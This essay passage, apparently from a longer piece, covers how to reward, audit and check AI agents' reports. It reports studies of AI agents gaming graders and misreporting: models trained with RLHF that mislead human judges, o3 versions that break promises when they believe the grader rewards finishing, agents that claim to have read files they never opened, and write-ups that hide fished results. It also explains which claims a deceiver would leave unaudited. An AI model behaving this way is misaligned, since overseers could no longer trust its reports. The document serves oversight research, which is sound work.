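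Rewarding the number of true claims is a poor substitute for a list of questions. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long factual answers. Software split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The researchers tried rewards based on accuracy, the number of supported claims (detail), and whether a model judge preferred the answer to one from a reference model (relevance).

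| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred it to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding the model for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate and detailed answers in the table, but the judge rated them lowest because the model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

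Chen and colleagues reduced the problem with a relevance term in the reward, but such terms don't always affect the reward enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study that reran several training methods, found that the relevance term in one reward contributed little. A true "filler claim" received as much reward as a true claim that answered the question.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) penalizes padding with a reward that takes the weighted harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the required content that the answer covers and the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. Suppose a report answers eight of ten required questions, but only 20 of its 40 claims are necessary and correct. The shares are 0.8 and 0.5, so with equal weights the score is about 0.62. Cutting 15 filler claims would raise it to 0.80. Somebody still has to list the required questions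 and decide what counts as necessary, and for an unusual repair the list may omit the most important question.

### Forecasts and the wait for January

A trainer can reward an observation like A within minutes by rerunning the tests. B (the slowdown came from a missing index) would take half a day to test in a real shop, but in training the developer can create the fault, for example by deleting an index from a fast database, and then ask the agent why the pages slowed. Bottman and Oblomkov similarly made one small change to working functions, so they knew in advance which ones were buggy.

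D is harder because its answer won't be known until February. The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the agent gives D an 80% chance, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the pages stay fast and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they slow down.

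An agent gets the best score on average by stating its real estimate. If the true chance is p and the agent states q, its expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If D has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 80% gives 0.22.

The Brier score also suggests how large the penalty for silence should be. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) penalized its model by either 0.25 or the maximum of 1 when it failed to give a usable forecast. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that, so the model can't expect to do better by staying silent than by forecasting honestly. The same method would work for C. An agent that states C with 60% confidence expects a penalty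 of 0.24, just under the 0.25 for leaving it out. A slightly higher penalty for leaving C out would give the agent a clearer reason to state it.

Several projects have trained models on real outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait for those outcomes by using questions that resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given range. Each evening the system collects questions, has a model search the web and forecast, and stores every step. The next evening, it looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. A developer could train agents to forecast the next day's load times at many shops, though this might not make the agents better at forecasting a sale two months away.

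Training on outcomes can also go wrong. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. If a model uses bad reasoning to predict that the January sale will go well, and it does, the model may learn to trust that reasoning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and says this is probably a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly.

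Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, but then the answers can leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knew it was answering in 2025 could infer that the answer was no, because a "yes" could not have been settled by then. Similarly, an agent forecasting last January's load times from a current copy of the database might notice an index added in February, after the site crashed.

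Paleka and colleagues also describe how a forecaster can gamble. If many questions depend on one event, a forecaster that commits to one outcome may score very well or very badly. A developer who trains ten agents and keeps the one with the best January score may therefore select one that gambled and got lucky, even though the Brier score rewards honesty on average.

Consistency checks can test a forecast before the event. Suppose the agent gives a 50% chance that traffic will double during the sale, a 60% chance that pages will stay fast if it does, and a 90% chance that they will if it doesn't. The overall chance that pages will stay fast should then be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%. If the agent puts that chance at 90%, at least one of its four numbers must be wrong, and the engineer can know this before the sale.

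*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared the results of a range of AI forecasters on ten such checks with their Brier scores. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to be more consistent improved its results only on the targeted checks and did not make its forecasts more accurate. Consistency therefore seems more useful for finding bad forecasts than as a reward. An agent could pass the simplest check, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, by giving 50% to everything.

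### Putting a probability on every claim

Researchers have used the Brier score to train models on questions whose answers can be graded immediately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They compared this with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

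| Training reward | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error on that task | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained on questions that require facts from several documents. Adding confidence to the reward nearly eliminated calibration error on these questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one. On unfamiliar tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than it was without training. The combined reward did much better, but its average calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

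The choice of scoring rule matters too. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, another common way to grade probabilities, can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with 50% confidence, it earns 0.5 for correctness on average and loses 0.69 on the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.19. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence, it earns 0. With the Brier score, the model does better by giving its best answer, which earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, than by giving the wrong one, which still earns 0.

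To adapt this method to marks, a developer could have the agent state, for each claim, the chance that a named overseer could settle it within the budget. The checker would try to settle a sample of the claims, and the agent's penalty for each would be the Brier score of its estimate. The agent would not have to decide which claims to mark during training. The report would mark every claim whose estimate was above some level, such as 80%. An engineer could raise the level to waste less time on false marks or lower it to miss fewer checks. The agent could still improve its average score by adding claims that are obviously checkable, so the list of required questions would remain necessary.

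Training a model to attach such numbers throughout a long text seems feasible. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to have a model put a confidence score on each sentence of a long answer. The method doesn't penalise a false sentence as such, but the model is meant to give it a low score. This is similar to separating the truth of a claim from the accuracy of its mark. But the scores express confidence, so a sentence that nobody can check could still get a high one.

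### Judgments and the people who grade them

The checker should reach no verdict on E, so the agent should leave it unmarked. The developer may still want to reward good judgments, which requires comparing them with the views of people or other models. It could ask ten engineers to make the same small change in the old design and the new one, then say which was easier to work with. The agent would predict the chance that a randomly chosen engineer prefers the new design, and lose reward equal to the prediction's Brier score. This replaces E with a forecast about opinion, which a vote can settle. But the vote measures agreement, which an agent can win by being persuasive.

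Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* how training can teach a model to mislead the people who judge its answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second program that imitates their ratings. The researchers compared the same models before and after RLHF. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each piece of code.

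After RLHF, people approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 points on the programming task. On the reading task, the model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

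Those models were small and are now old, and the judges were short of time, but so is an engineer with half an hour to check forty claims. Marks with pointers offer some protection, because persuasive writing can't change the result of a rerun test. The programming task shows the limit of that protection. To imitate what human testers tend to do, the model was rewarded for any program that passed the two simplest tests, and it learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the testers' own checks. An agent that writes its own pointers could likewise direct the engineer to an easy check, so the trainer should sometimes run a harder check than the agent suggested and compare the verdicts.

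### Confessions, and honesty that nobody rewards

Later work has tried to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for impressing a grader. In December 2025, OpenAI published research on "confessions", in which a model writes a separate account of what it did wrong after its main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. Other researchers found that training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also made them more willing to admit to hidden goals in tests.

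The same arrangement would work for marks. The agent would finish its report, then mark the claims an overseer could check now, and only the accuracy of the marks would affect the second reward. An agent that had misreported C would then have no reason, at least in that step, to hide that C was checkable. But training on the second step changes the same model that writes the report, so it might learn to write reports that are easy to mark. *Split Personality Training* avoids this side effect by training a small add-on that is switched off while the main model writes its answer.

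Honest reporting can vary widely between training runs when it isn't rewarded. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that often admitted when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only solved puzzles. The trained models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding, moved the share of admitted failures from 19% to 85%. Larger models also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, although their puzzle-solving varied more than the small models' did.

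A developer might first teach an agent to mark its claims and then train it on software repair. These results suggest that marking could survive in one run and nearly vanish in the next, while the agents' repairs looked equally good. An explicit rule helped a great deal in one of the study's side experiments, in which Feng and colleagues taught the model to open with a polite phrase. The phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs when nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, but when a label in the prompt did, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. "Mark every claim that this engineer can settle in half a day" is far harder to follow than a rule about a label, so a developer would still need to measure how well the agent marks its claims after every run.

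### Marking for the grader

A model might also learn to place marks because it believes a grader wants them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of motive in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at the expense of honesty, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For a second copy, they reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

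| Version of the model | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version appeared very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. o3 is now an old model, and the versions that Højmark and colleagues tested had not had the safety training that a released model gets. But the growing gap is a reason for caution about any scheme that rewards marks. An agent could mark accurately throughout training because it had learned what the checker looks for, then mark carelessly in a shop where it believed nobody was checking.

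A developer could run the same kind of test on marks. One copy of the agent would read documents in which the grader counts marks, and another would read documents in which the grader compares each mark with a checker's verdict. In both sets, the shop's owner would want accurate marks. If the first copy marked D and E far more often than the second, the agent would be choosing its marks to suit the grader. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise this kind of set-up as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want. So the owner would still need to check some marks on real reports, without telling the agent which ones.

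## Auditing the marks

An agent that marked its claims accurately in training may not do so in a real shop, so somebody has to sample its claims and try to settle them. The sample has to include unmarked claims. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by marking only the one or two easiest claims in each report.

Suppose an auditor collects several months of the agent's reports. They contain 1,000 claims, of which the agent marked 600. She picks 100 marked and 100 unmarked claims at random and tries to settle each one as the shop's engineer would, with the same server access and no more than half a day. She can't settle 8 of the marked claims, and she can settle 25 of the unmarked ones. Scaling up gives these estimates:

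| | Checkable now | Not checkable now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 552 | 48 (false marks) | 600 |
| Unmarked | 100 (missed marks) | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 652 | 348 | 1,000 |

So 92% of the marks are correct, and the agent marked 552 of about 652 checkable claims, or 85%. With samples of 100, the share of correct marks could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, and the share of checkable claims it marked from about 80% to 89%.

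The auditor and the shop should agree beforehand on the rule for settling a claim. Zhao also recommends naming the missing record whenever an auditor can't reach a verdict. The audit's timing matters too, because a mark on claim C (that the repair changed no customer record) that was correct in December will look false in March if the hosting company has since deleted the log behind it.

The auditor should also note whether each claim she settles is true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, similarly uses separate verdicts for whether the agent's own records support a claim and whether the claim is factually verified, refuted or neither. Suppose 2 of the 92 checkable claims in the marked sample are false, as are 6 of the 25 claims with missed marks. Scaled up, that is 12 false claims among the 552 marked checkable claims and 24 among the 100 unmarked ones. The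 agent would have left two-thirds of its false checkable claims unmarked, but only 15% of all its checkable claims. An agent trained to mark only claims it expects to pass would produce this pattern, and an audit that only counted false and missed marks wouldn't reveal it.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 300 marked claims and finds no false marks. If 1% of the agent's marks were false, the chance of drawing 300 correct marks in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate of false marks is below about 1%. This result applies only to the version of the agent she sampled, and only if the agent couldn't tell which reports she would pick.

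Even when a small share of claims are wrong, a large share of reports can contain an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies from the companies' filings. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

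If errors were independent, a memo with n claims and an error rate of p would contain at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Codex, OpenAI's agent, that formula gives 68%, because its memos averaged 63 claims and it had the highest error rate, 1.77%. The actual figure was 37%, because its errors came in clusters, with about three in each affected memo. In one memo, it wrote in several places that Home Depot hadn't disclosed its comparable sales growth, though the company had. When errors cluster like this, an auditor learns much less from checking a hundred claims from three reports than from checking a hundred claims from a hundred reports.

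### Which kinds of claim fail

Luo and colleagues sorted claims by kind and used a different check for each. Software looked up current figures, recalculated growth rates and searched the text for causes. Wrong figures accounted for 61% to 88% of each agent's contradicted claims, and miscalculated growth for another 6% to 25%. Codex also wrongly claimed 132 times that a company had not disclosed something. Like C, those are claims that something is absent, which are easy to make after a careless search.

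The checks on forecasts and judgments found almost no errors. The check on management's forecasts found no contradictions in any agent's claims, but it compared the memo only with what the company had predicted, not with what happened later. Judgments such as "the outlook is constructive" were labeled "not applicable", a label that also covered disclaimers and made up 8% to 19% of claims. Some memos presented events after the reporting period as established facts, and the software tended to label these "unverified" because no sentence in the filings contradicted them. A low error rate from such an audit therefore mostly measures the accuracy of claims about observations.

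Even for observations, the true rate may be higher. People reviewed 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188. Luo and colleagues described a similar review of claims labelled "verified" but left the results blank, so the share of errors the software missed is unknown.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports much closer to the shop's. They started with real conversations in which a developer challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent admitted the problem, then compared 339 such claims with the agents' records. Some claims had more than one fault, so the shares for each kind of fault add up to more than 100%.

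| Fault | Share of claims | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "The repair is finished", but one page still runs the slow query |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All 312 tests pass", but the agent saw only a line saying that the tests ran |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | "The slowdown came from a missing index", but the restart could also explain it |
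| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The tests passed, but on last week's version |

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. In one case, an agent had to ensure that every version of a database table, whether new, rebuilt or recovered, had the same indexes. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for any table whose key was already in the new form. An auditor who reran the tests would have seen them pass. To catch the error, she would have had to check each of the task's requirements separately.

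The 339 claims include only errors that a developer noticed, so they are not a fair sample of all errors. People notice when a page still hangs but seldom discover that an agent named the wrong cause for a fault that has gone away. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined 435 reports chosen without regard to complaints, and 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the records.

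### True sentences in a misleading report

An audit of claims can't catch what a report leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

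The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable wrote in its working notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but didn't disclose that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

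The shop's agent could do the same with load times. Suppose the pages take 180 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 between tests. The fastest of nine tests will average about 150 milliseconds, even if the agent changes nothing. If the agent reports "Pages loaded in 150 milliseconds", an auditor could confirm the claim from the test log. The mark would be correct, but the owner would still have the wrong idea of how fast her pages usually load.

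Financial auditors routinely check whether the recorded events happened and, separately, whether the records include every event, as Zhao explains. An auditor of AI reports can do the same. She can look for the report's claims in the logs, then take fifty random commands from the logs and ask whether the owner needed to know about any that the report omits. This second check would quickly turn up eight other speed tests that the report left out.

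Omissions seem to be common. Tara Research Team's *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files. The agents failed to read every file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all runs were therefore misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

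### Auditing with software

People can't check 200 claims from every agent each quarter, so software will probably do much of the auditing. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the agent's earlier records. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the ones people had judged unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model without guidance on the typical faults caught 60%. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (September 2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott reported that the best model caught 99% of single errors planted in policy research papers, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier.

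A model used as an auditor can share the agent's blind spots. One precaution is to plant some errors in the auditor's workload and count how many it catches. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for research, extracts 50 claims from a report, corrupts a random selection, and gives all of them to an AI auditor along with the underlying files. If the shop adds 20 false marks to a quarter's sample and the auditor catches 16, she is probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too. So if she also found 8 false marks that weren't planted, there are probably about 10. That estimate may be low, because planted errors may be easier to find than errors an agent makes on its own.

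The auditor also needs records that the agent didn't write. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A cryptographic seal on that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. Outsiders often can't get even the agent's own records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that the code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. An owner who hires an agent from a vendor should put access to the logs in the contract.

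### Keeping a log of forecasts

D (pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale) needs a different procedure because nobody can check in December whether it is true. The shop can record the forecast on the day the agent makes it, with a date and a rule for deciding the result. The entry might read: "Recorded 5 December 2026. The hosting company's monitor will show an average load time under 200 milliseconds in at least 99% of the hours from 2 to 31 January. Probability 80%. To be settled on 1 February. Void if the shop cancels the sale."

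The rule matters because D is ambiguous. If pages load in 150 milliseconds on most days but take two seconds on the first morning, the vendor will say D came true and the owner will say it didn't. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log, and software should enter every forecast automatically. If the agent could choose which forecasts to log, or delete the wrong ones in January, its record would look better than it was.

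On 1 February the shop can calculate D's Brier score, but it can't learn much about the forecaster from one result. A vendor that serves many shops could learn more. If its agents made 50 unrelated forecasts at 80%, about 40 should come true, give or take 6. If only 30 did, the agents would almost certainly be overconfident, and owners could adjust the next 80% forecast downward accordingly.

### When a false statement pays

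An audit can also discourage false statements, but only if the speaker expects to lose by making them. In its simplest form, the condition is

chance of audit × penalty > gain from the false statement.

Suppose a vendor earns an extra $300 whenever its agent reports a clean repair. If the auditor checks one in ten claims like C and always catches a false one, the penalty must exceed $3,000. If she catches only 90% of the false claims she checks, it must exceed $3,333. The penalty may be a refund, a lost contract or, during training, a lower reward. An agent doesn't pay fines, so the condition applies to the vendor's incentives and to the behaviour that training reinforces.

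A fixed penalty protects some claims much better than others. In this invented example, the penalty is $5,000 and the vendor gains $300 from each false statement.

| Claim | Chance that an audit exposes it if false | Expected penalty | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 312 tests pass | 20% | $1,000 | No |
| C: no customer record changed | 10% | $500 | No |
| D: fast through the sale | 5% | $250 | Yes |
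| B: slowdown from a missing index | 2% | $100 | Yes |
| E: new design easier to maintain | 0% | $0 | Yes |

A speaker who wanted to mislead would keep A and C accurate and put the false statements in B, D and E. Accurate statements about tests and records would help the speaker mislead, because an overseer who confirms them may trust the rest of the report more. The speaker could also reword C so that nobody could determine whether it is true, much as companies try to bring statements of fact under the securities safe harbor for forecasts.

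The shop can fix B by auditing it more often. Any rate above 6% would be enough, or about $30 per claim at $500 a check. For D, the vendor may have gone out of business or replaced the agent by February, so holding back part of the fee makes the penalty easier to collect.

No audit rate works for E, because a claim that never resolves has no chance of being exposed as false, so the expected penalty is zero. The shop can only reduce the gain side of the inequality, by giving no extra reward for E and not basing decisions on it unless the agent adds something checkable, such as a trial in which engineers make the same change to both designs.

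### What silence tells the owner

If auditors punish false statements, an agent with bad news may be safest saying nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why silence need not protect a seller. If buyers know that the seller knows something about a product and can prove it, they should treat silence as bad news.

Suppose four vendors have each repaired a database, and their repairs altered 0, 10, 20 and 30 customer records. Each vendor can prove its number or stay silent, but can't lie. If all four are silent, the owner expects 15 altered records from each. The vendor with 0 gains by proving it. The owner then expects an average of 20 from the remaining three, so the vendor with 10 gains by proving its number too. The average for the last two is 25, so the vendor with 20 does the same. Only the vendor with 30 is left, and the owner can infer its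 number even if it stays silent.

The argument holds only if proof is easy to provide, lying is unprofitable (so the inequality above applies again), the owner notices the silence, and she knows that the vendor has the information. The last condition often fails for AI agents. Suppose 5% of repairs alter a customer record, and the agent compares the records after 70% of repairs, whether or not one has changed. It reports good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. It is then silent after 33.5% of repairs (the 30% with no comparison plus 5% of the 70%), and a record has changed in about 15% of those cases. Silence should therefore triple the owner's estimate of the chance that a record changed, but leave her far from certain. If the tool log shows that the agent ran the comparison and stayed silent, she can be certain that one changed.

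People don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. In laboratory experiments that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, senders tended to withhold unfavourable numbers, and receivers were not suspicious enough when they did. A fixed list of questions for every report would help readers notice omissions, because a blank beside "Did any customer record change?" is hard to miss. The list would help little with D and E, since the agent can't prove either one and its silence about proof is uninformative.

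### Liars and checkable detail

In 2014, the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed the "verifiability approach" to detecting lies. They reasoned that a liar wants to seem forthcoming but fears that an investigator will check the details, and so prefers details that nobody can check. For a liar, "I walked around for a while" is safer than "I paid by card at the chemist's at ten past four". An interviewer using the approach counts how many details involve a named witness or a record such as a phone call, a payment or camera footage.

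In a 2021 meta-analysis, Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars by about half a standard deviation. If an interviewer compared a random truth teller with a random liar, picking the one who gave more checkable details as the truth teller would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which isn't nearly reliable enough to justify accusing anybody. The gap has generally been larger in experiments where interviewers warned people beforehand that they would check the details. Truth tellers respond to the warning by adding checkable details, and liars usually have few to add.

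Counting checkable details to judge honesty probably carries over poorly to AI agents, at least for now. The agents in Tara Research Team's tests claimed to have read files that their transcripts showed they had never opened, which is the sort of lie a careful human would avoid. Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues found came with real edits and passing tests, so a count of checkable details would have made those reports look honest. An agent can also add fifty true but trivial details with almost no effort.

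That could change if developers train agents against auditors, since training would then favour false statements where no auditor looks. An auditor might also use the count to compare an agent's reports with each other. If its reports on similar repairs usually contain 25 checkable claims and one contains 9, the auditor has a reason to start with that one. A shop could also try the warning, telling the agent before half of its jobs that an engineer will check the details, then see whether those reports contain more checkable claims and whether the claims are true.

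### A proof that text is not enough

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that a supervisor with a limited budget cannot establish from text alone whether a model is honest about what it knows. Both of the paper's theorems depend heavily on their assumptions.

The first theorem concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question. For example, someone might ask what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should give the conclusion in a world where the study exists and decline to answer in a world where it doesn't. Mason and Anand define a model as honest if it gives the right response with probability at least 1 − ε in each world. If ε is 0.1, the model would have to answer with at least 90% probability and decline with at least 90% probability. These add up to at least 180%, so no such model exists.

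This is correct, but it concerns what information the model has, and it would hold even if the supervisor could see everything inside the model. The definition also treats ignorance as dishonesty. A model that replied "I don't know of such a study" in both worlds would be giving a true answer, but would fail the definition's test in the first world. The assumption also doesn't fit the shop's agent when it reports A, because the agent has read the test results, which depend on whether the tests pass.

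The second theorem allows the model to look things up. It assumes instead that checking a particular plausible answer requires more resources than the supervisor has, so she sees the same text whether the answer is true or invented. She therefore gives it the same reward either way, and training can't teach the model to tell true from invented. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only the text or the previous supervisor's verdict.

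The theorem assumes a fixed budget for checking each answer, and its result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose the engineer can spend $25 per claim and B costs $500 to check. Under Mason and Anand's assumption, she never checks B. But she could save the money and check one such claim in twenty, chosen at random. True and false versions of B would then earn different rewards on average, and a penalty of more than twenty times the gain would make the false version unprofitable. The assumption also fails for D if she waits, because D costs almost nothing to check in February. Mason and Anand say that their result concerns supervision after release, not training under a larger budget, so the theorem also doesn't apply to a developer who creates a database fault and knows its cause.

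The theorem also doesn't cover supervisors who see more than text. The paper's examples include supervisors who see the probabilities the model assigned to its words, have records of where information came from, or use a second judge who goes back to the original material. A tick that the model types beside A is only more text, so the theorem would still apply. It no longer applies to the engineer if the mark points to a log that the agent can't edit.

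Mason and Anand's experiments suggest that text is more informative than their summary implies. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The models answered correctly, or rightly declined to answer, 75.8% of the time. When a judge checked the longest 30% of answers and withdrew any that were made up, accuracy rose to 87.6%. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to only about 83%, so length, which anyone can see in the text, was a useful guide to which answers to check. Choosing them by the model's internal uncertainty raised accuracy to 90.2%.

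The models' stated confidence was also a clue to which answers were invented. In a random pair of one true answer and one invention, the invention had the higher stated confidence 64% to 72% of the time, so a supervisor could have checked the most confident answers first. Training could remove either clue, since a model can learn to write shorter inventions or to state less confidence.

The theorem applies most clearly to claims that will always take too many resources to check and have no outside record. Part of E is a claim of this kind. A log can show whether the agent opened both versions of the code, and a trial can show which one engineers work with faster, but neither can establish whether the agent's stated opinion matches the conclusion it reached while doing the work.
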